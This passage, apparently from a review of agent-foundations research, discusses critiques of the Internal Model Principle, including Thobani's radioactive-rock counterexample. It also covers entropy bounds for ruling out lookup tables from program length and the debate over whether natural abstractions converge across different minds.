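In May 2025 Harwood published a second post, which lists seven ways to improve the principle. He accepts the proof and believes that the linear version describes useful regulators. He also likes the idea that a model should follow how the environment changes. But he objects that the principle does not carry over to agents.

Several of the proposals concern the controller's isolation inside K. In many real systems, the error becomes small but never reaches zero, and the controller keeps correcting itself from observations. Harwood therefore wants a version of the principle that allows non-autonomous controllers. Treating small errors as zero might be enough for some systems, but he doubts it would work for all, since small errors could grow in a chaotic system.

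He also wants a causal link between the world and the model. Two accurate clocks, one in Aberystwyth and one in Brighton, satisfy the principle, so each counts as a model of the other. If someone breaks the Brighton clock, the Aberystwyth clock keeps running. Harwood expects an agent's model to change when the world does.

An isolated deterministic controller also can't track random events, because it receives no information about them. Harwood proposes adding randomness to the environment and letting the controller respond to it. The Good Regulator Theorem and Touchette and Lloyd's theorem already cover regulators that respond to random environments, but those regulators do not model how the environment changes. He suggests looking for a way to combine the two approaches.

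The theorem applies only where the system already stays in the good states, so the controller need not model anything else. But a person with a detailed model of utopia and no model of the present world would not know how to get to utopia. Harwood also wants a theorem in which the controller models the bad states as well. He wants it to include optimisation, by starting the system in a bad state and requiring the controller to move it to a good one. He also wants it to allow for degrees of goodness, whereas Wonham only distinguishes good states from the rest.

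Finally, the conditions are too easy to satisfy. Since α can include any influence or none, the "controller" need not control anything. Harwood proposes representing the controller's actions explicitly and setting a stricter standard for agent-like behaviour, so that passive objects such as rocks do not meet it.

Harwood concluded that Wonham's conditions are neither necessary nor sufficient for agent-like behaviour. He still values the principle as an example of a result that looks like a useful selection theorem but isn't one.

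### Thobani's rock

The rock comes from *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle* (Thobani, 2024), a philosophy paper that Harwood found halfway through writing his list. Thobani observed that researchers in neuroscience, psychology and robotics cite the Good Regulator Theorem and the Internal Model Principle as proof that agents need internal models. Thobani argued that neither supports this, because both define "model" so loosely that things which plainly aren't models qualify. Thobani's example against the Good Regulator Theorem is a putter held at one angle on a green where every putt goes in, which is a constant regulator like the brake on the dial.

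The Internal Model Principle requires a one-to-one match, which is harder to satisfy. Thobani's first example against it is the suspension spring on a bicycle. The spring has a different length for each height of the ground under the front wheel, and when the ground levels out, the length stops changing. The spring meets all the conditions, so it counts as a model of the terrain. But the ground sets the spring's length at each moment, and the spring has no other information about the terrain, so nobody could use it to simulate the road ahead.

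A defender of the principle could add a rule that the environment must not affect the controller at all in good states. This excludes the spring but not the rock. In the rock example, waves reach a beach every hour, alternately high and low. The first wave throws the rock far up the beach if it is high, or drags it down to the seabed if it is low. No later wave moves the rock. The rock is radioactive, and its decay works as a clock.

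The rock's location thus records the first wave, and its radioactivity shows how many hours have passed. If the rock is on the beach, the wave is high at even hours and low at odd hours, and if it is on the seabed, the pattern is reversed. When the rock's states are grouped by the wave they indicate, the groups match the waves one to one and change in step with them. The same construction works for any deterministic environment and any object that contains a clock and a lasting trace of how the environment started.

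Thobani considers whether a person could use the rock to predict the waves, and objects that a clock that never repeats has infinitely many states, so in general no finite list could sort them into groups. This argument is weak for this particular rock, since odd and even hours are easy to tell apart. Thobani's stronger objection is that the rock itself doesn't use the match for anything. On Thobani's account, a genuine model must provide predictions that an agent can use to guide its actions.

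Harwood would respond to the rock by raising the standard for behaviour, so that it no longer counts as an agent, while Thobani would raise the standard for models, so that the rock's states no longer count as a model. The agent-like structure problem needs both changes, because a match that a system never used would not show that it had a world model, even if the system behaved exactly like an agent.

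Harwood wants the model to respond to the world, while Thobani thinks a model should, at least to some degree, keep working without contact with it. The two demands are compatible. For example, a ship's navigator estimates the ship's position from its speed and heading, then corrects the estimate when land comes into view. The Internal Model Principle covers only what happens between such corrections.

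### A later fellow's version

A later Dovetail fellow, with help from Harwood and Altair, first simplified the principle and then proposed a replacement. The fellow noted that feedback structure and detectability matter mainly because together they imply the third part of the theorem, so one can instead assume directly that no two joint states in X₊ share a controller state. The theorem then reduces to the observation that a relabelled copy of a system changes in step with the original, which hardly needs proving. This supports the criticism that the theorem assumes its conclusion, and the fellow suggested treating the principle as a definition of "internal model".

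The replacement starts from what an outsider could learn about the whole system by examining the controller. For each joint state, the outsider knows the controller's present state and its next state, which the fellow calls its plan. The plan rules out every successor in which the controller is in some other state. The fellow defines the internal model by the successors that remain, and the model is exact if every joint state has only one left.

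Suppose that two clocks each alternate between 0 and 1, and that the first is the controller. When both show 0, the pair has four conceivable next states. An outside observer who knows that the first clock will show 1 next can narrow these to (1, 0) and (1, 1). If the observer also knows that clocks which agree always continue to agree, only (1, 1) remains. The first clock's next state alone gives information only about that clock, and Harwood concedes that a controller "modelling" itself in this way still sounds trivial.

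The fellow considers five of Harwood's seven proposals at least partly met:

| Harwood's proposal | The later version |
|---|---|
| Allow controllers that are not autonomous | Drops the assumption of autonomy |
| Link the model causally to the world | Infers the model from the controller's behaviour in the world |
| Make the conditions harder to satisfy | Makes the controller part of the dynamics, but the conditions remain easy to satisfy |
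| Cover the whole world | Gives some information about every state, and potentially more about good ones |
| Include optimisation | Not addressed |
| Include randomness | Not addressed |
| Represent the controller's actions | Has no explicit actions, but a controller that never changes gives no information |

The heater stuck on low shows the clearest improvement. Under the original principle it has a trivially perfect model, but under this definition its plan rules nothing out. The causal link is less convincing, since the definition includes no test of how interfering with the environment affects the controller.

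The lack of optimisation is the most serious gap, because a selection theorem needs some standard of success to select for. The fellow compared two controllers that push a position on a number line towards zero. One always reaches zero, while the other usually ends up in a loop of four nearby states. The fellow had no general result that better control requires a better model. Richens and colleagues have such a result for agents that can achieve many goals, and the fellow hopes to prove something similar for a wider class of systems.

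## Lookup tables and natural abstractions

The lookup table is the standard counterexample to the idea that a system's structure can be inferred from its behaviour. For any machine and any finite list of inputs, someone could build a second machine that stores the first machine's output for each input and looks it up when needed. The two machines behave identically on those inputs, even if only the first plans its moves.

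In *Ruling Out Lookup Tables*, published in February 2025, Harwood showed that one extra fact, the length of the program, can rule out a lookup table. A table for adding 1 to a number needs a new row for each number tested, while a program that does the addition stays the same length. Harwood calls the idea unsurprising and wrote the post to quantify it.

### The shortest possible table

Harwood counts a program as a lookup table if it stores a representation of every input and output and answers by searching through them. These representations can be abbreviated. Storing 100 inputs and their 100 outputs in full, at a billion bits each, would take about 200 billion bits, but the table could instead store a short codeword for each string and use a separate routine to translate between the two.

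Suppose the table has m entries, half of them inputs and half outputs. The i-th distinct string appears nᵢ times and has a codeword of lᵢ bits, so the table's length is the sum of the nᵢlᵢ. The codewords can't all be short, because the program has to tell where one ends and the next begins. The Kraft–McMillan inequality sets the limit. Each codeword of l bits contributes 2⁻ˡ to a sum that can't exceed 1. The codewords 0, 10 and 11, for example, contribute a half, a quarter and a quarter, which leaves no room for a fourth codeword.

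The shortest table uses the whole budget. Shortening a codeword slightly saves bits in proportion to how often it appears, and costs budget in proportion to the share it already takes up. If the ratio of saving to cost differed between two codewords, lengthening one and shortening the other would make the table smaller. At the minimum the ratio is therefore the same for all of them, which means that each codeword's share of the budget equals its share of the entries, nᵢ/m. Its length is then log₂(m/nᵢ), and the length of the whole table is

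L = Σ nᵢ log₂(m/nᵢ) = mH,

where H is the entropy of an entry picked at random. A program shorter than L that answers all m/2 inputs correctly can't be only a table.

If entries average 4 bits, for instance, a 1,000-bit program is too short to be a table of more than 250 entries, or 125 inputs with their outputs. The average grows with the table, since a larger table has more strings to tell apart. When all m entries are different, each codeword needs log₂ m bits, and 71 correct answers are enough to rule out a 1,000-bit table. If the function always gives the same output, that output can have a very short codeword, and ruling out the table takes 114 correct answers. Harwood therefore advises anyone testing a black box to choose inputs that should lead to varied outputs. His example is a million-bit program that seems to add a thousand zeros to the end of any string, where about 31,500 correct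 answers rule out a table of that length.

Harwood calls the formula a hard bound, but it assumes that inputs and outputs share one code. Separate codes for the two columns could save up to a bit per entry, which would raise 31,500 to about 33,300. Usually, though, the formula underestimates the bits needed by far more than this, because it omits the routines that search the table and translate the codewords. For the 100 inputs of a billion bits each, it gives only about 1,530 bits, but a routine that turned the codewords back into those inputs would be enormous if the inputs were random strings.

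A program can pass the test without computing the expected function, if it computes another function that agrees on every input tried. Harwood describes the result as a "(very weak!) selection theorem". It requires knowing the program's length, which is itself a fact about structure, before inferring anything more about structure from behaviour.

### Programs that are partly tables

Several readers doubted that tables and computations are distinct. One asked about a program that does a simple calculation and then looks up the result. Harwood discussed the function f(x) = (x mod 10)², which squares the last digit of a whole number. A program could find the last digit by arithmetic and then look up its square in a table of ten entries. It would return 49 for 7, 17 and 1,000,007, and its length would not grow with the number of inputs it handled, so enough tests would show that it is not only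 a table.

Harwood counts this program as computing the function, by his "slightly arbitrary criteria". He argues that a pure table has an identifiable row for each input, even when its entries are compressed. The hybrid has no row for 1,000,007, and it gets that input right because it contains a general fact about f, that only the last digit matters. He concedes that his test can't detect the small table inside the hybrid. A test that excluded tables from every part of a program would have to use the number of distinct outputs, and this function has only ten.

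The same reader proposed a program that can check an answer but can't calculate one directly, so it tries candidates until one passes. Harwood replied that checking whether y = f(x) requires calculating f(x) first. The reader answered that it doesn't, because someone who can't solve an equation can still test possible solutions by substituting them in. The reader is right, but a guess-and-check program stores no pairs of inputs and outputs, so it isn't a table by Harwood's definition and doesn't affect the bound.

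### Why structure matters when behaviour is the same

Another commenter questioned the point of the exercise, arguing that, for most practical purposes, calculating a function is just a very good way of compressing its lookup table and the difference between two programs hardly matters if they always give the same answers.

Harwood agreed about programs that give the same output for every conceivable input. But in the cases that interest him, there are far more possible inputs than the system could store, so a finite table must fail on some of them. People do not carry a representation of every sensation they might have, and a language model is too small to store every sentence someone could type into it. Harwood imagines two AIs that perform equally well in training, one by computing the best strategy and the other by looking it up. He expects them to behave differently outside the training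 environment.

This is also why he thinks the agent-like structure problem matters for safety. If researchers know that a system is built like an agent, they can better predict what it will do in situations where nobody has observed it. And if they know that selecting for some behaviour tends to produce agent-like structure, they can avoid selecting for that behaviour, even when it looks harmless, because the structure could be dangerous in other situations.

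The commenter replied that a tester can try a very broad range of inputs, that nobody has built a pure table large enough to matter, and that knowing which algorithm a system runs is nearly always more useful than knowing that it isn't a table. Harwood said they had no substantive disagreement. The commenter's last point limits what the bound contributes to safety, since a predictable calculator and a scheming planner would both pass the test.

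### The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis

Knowing what concepts a system uses, and whether people could recognise them, would also help to predict what it will do. Wentworth's *Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* describes abstraction as summarising whatever information in one part of the world is relevant far away from it. A litre of air contains more than 10²² molecules, but its pressure, volume and temperature are enough for nearly all purposes outside the container. Wentworth hypothesises that most human concepts are summaries of this kind, and that a wide range of minds will arrive at roughly the same ones.

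*Natural Abstractions*, a review of this research, separates the claim about convergence from the Redundant Information Hypothesis, a mathematical account of what the abstractions are. Roughly, the abstractions capture information that is repeated across many parts of the world. For example, almost any moderate-sized sample of trees from a species is enough to estimate the species' genome.

Harwood's *Abstractions are not Natural*, published in November 2024 after a conversation with Altair and other fellows, rejected the claim about convergence. He argued that minds that share abstractions do so almost entirely because they are alike, not because the world comes already divided up. He asked when two systems with different abstractions would count as evidence against the hypothesis. He thought its defenders would explain away each example by pointing to some difference between the systems.

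One such difference is in the senses. If two otherwise identical systems explore the same world, one through a colour camera and the other through a black-and-white one, only the first will form the concept "blue". Defenders of the hypothesis would attribute this to the difference in cameras. Another difference is in experience. An inhabitant of North Sentinel Island, whose people live almost entirely cut off from the outside world, has no concept of a laptop. This would be a problem for the hypothesis only if the islander moved to a city, programmed for ten hours a day and still didn't form the concept.

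Harwood then turned to limits on memory and processing power. He imagined a game on a 6-by-6 grid of black and white pixels, in which a player moves a cursor and can flip the pixel under it. The player scores a point for each black pixel in the top half and each white pixel in the bottom half. A program with plenty of memory can play perfectly from a lookup table, with separate instructions for each of the 36 positions. If training penalises long programs, it is more likely to produce one that sorts the positions into "top half" and "bottom half" and applies one rule to each. Only the second program uses an abstraction, although both play equally well.

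Harwood's critics disputed the remaining condition most. He gave two systems the same grid, the same view of it and the same pressure to be brief, but different goals. System A wants the top half black and the bottom half white. System B wants the 20 pixels around the edge white and the 16 in the middle black. Harwood expects A to form the concepts "top half" and "bottom half", and B to form "outer rim" and "middle square", because neither has any use for the other's concepts. Honeybees have a concept for the dance that tells them where to find nectar. People learned it too, but only because some of them wanted to understand bees and spent years studying them.

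Harwood argued that if the hypothesis covers only minds with similar senses, surroundings, limits and goals, it comes close to what he called the "Trivial Abstractions Hypothesis", the claim that identical minds use the same abstractions. He challenged defenders to name an abstraction that minds would share even if they differed in all four respects, and said that, in a combative mood, he would offer to design a mind without it.

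He also suggested ways to rescue the idea. Altair had proposed to him that small changes in goals might cause only small changes in abstractions, while a very different set of abstractions would require exponentially different goals. Alternatively, the world might have an objectively best set of abstractions that many minds never adopt, just as general relativity can be the right account of gravity without everyone believing it. A researcher could then try to prove a selection theorem about concepts, showing that no agent does better than chance at a goal unless the goal can be stated in those abstractions.

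### Strange goals and ordinary means

In the fullest reply, a commenter accepted that the systems must share an environment but rejected the other three conditions. The commenter pointed out that people can't see infrared or radio waves but developed concepts for both as their abilities grew. Different goals and constraints should not prevent convergence either, as long as they reward general-purpose capabilities and the system acquires them. The commenter agreed that a failure to converge in such cases would falsify the hypothesis. On this view, each environment has a discrete set of natural abstractions. Weak or specialised agents use different parts of the set, and highly capable ones can use nearly all of it.

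Harwood restated the argument to check that he had understood it. An agent that cares only that certain atoms end up in certain exact positions would still have to act in the world to get them there, so it would need the usual abstractions even though its goal involves none of them. The commenter called this "dead-on" but made one correction, that an agent could do without natural abstractions, for example by simulating everything at the quantum level, but would need exponentially more computing power or data. Reasoning that is both efficient and correct has to use them.

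Wentworth had defended the same view months earlier in a conversation with Martín Soto, which someone pointed out to Harwood when his post was nearly finished. In *Natural abstractions are observer-dependent* (Soto, 2024), Wentworth compares some goals to a board game whose players learn how to win only late in the game. Until then, it makes sense to gather resources, information and general-purpose tools, which requires concepts with many uses. The idea comes from his version of the Good Regulator Theorem, in which a regulator must store a summary before it knows which decision it will face.

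Soto had asked whether pressure would still be a useful concept to someone who cared about the position of a single particle. Wentworth replied that the motion of a gas is chaotic, so without extremely precise measurements nobody could predict the particle's later position any better than the pressure, volume and temperature allow. But he agreed that what an observer can measure determines which summaries are natural, so different summaries might be natural for an observer with different senses. Soto concluded that natural abstractions depend on the observer in principle, but that capable agents will probably overcome most of the difference by building instruments such as thermal cameras.

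In the comments on that conversation, Brill raised an objection that also applies to the reply Harwood received. Even if all capable agents share the concepts they use to pursue their goals, their final goals may be arbitrary, and an agent with a strange goal needs extra concepts to represent it. Brill doubted that anyone but a religious Jew would naturally form the concept of a kosher animal. People might find an AI's extra concepts very hard to understand, because each could depend on many layers of unfamiliar lower-level concepts. Wentworth hopes to find an AI's goal inside it and replace that goal with a better one, but the goal may be the part that people are least able to understand.

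Other readers criticised Harwood's examples. One imagined both pixel players on the same board, where A would have to learn "outer rim" and "middle square" to predict B's moves. This shows that A can need B's concepts without sharing B's goal, but only because B has become part of A's environment. Another reader cited Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind but learned to speak through touch, as evidence that people with very different senses can master the same concepts. A commenter called deepthoughtlife said that counting numbers, "underwater", "empty" and "heavier" were obviously natural abstractions, and called the post confused and somewhat hostile. Harwood apologised and said he had not meant to be hostile.

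He told the commenter who replied most fully that the reply had cleared up a lot, and that his own remarks about limited memory had tried to make the same point about cost. After another reader said the post should have made clear that it was exploratory, he promised to label his next one. But he did not withdraw his thesis, and he complained that the hypothesis kept shifting. When he pointed out that many systems don't converge, people tended to agree and then move to another part of the theory, without treating the lack of convergence as evidence against the theory. He quoted three posts that explicitly predict convergence and asked one defender what would count as strong evidence against the hypothesis. The defender answered that a failure to find convergence in how different AI systems represent reality would count.

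The argument about means answers much of Harwood's case. It still relies on agents being alike in having limited computing power, but every physical agent meets that condition, whereas few share the same senses or goals. However, the argument narrows the hypothesis. If the hypothesis concerns only highly capable generalists, then bees, tarantulas and tiny pixel programs can't be evidence for or against it.

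Harwood had asked whether anyone had worked out mathematically how far agents can differ and still share abstractions. *Natural Abstraction* addresses the closely related question of when agents with different goals prefer the same information. It builds on David Blackwell's theorem that if one source of information is a garbled copy of another, every decision-maker does at least as well with the original. Very weak natural abstractions exist under weak conditions, but strong ones exist in only some examples. In some cases they exist only at certain levels of capability, and the best summary for an agent that can store a little may have nothing in common with the best summary for one that can store more. Two agents with the same goals and surroundings could then use unrelated concepts because one has more memory.
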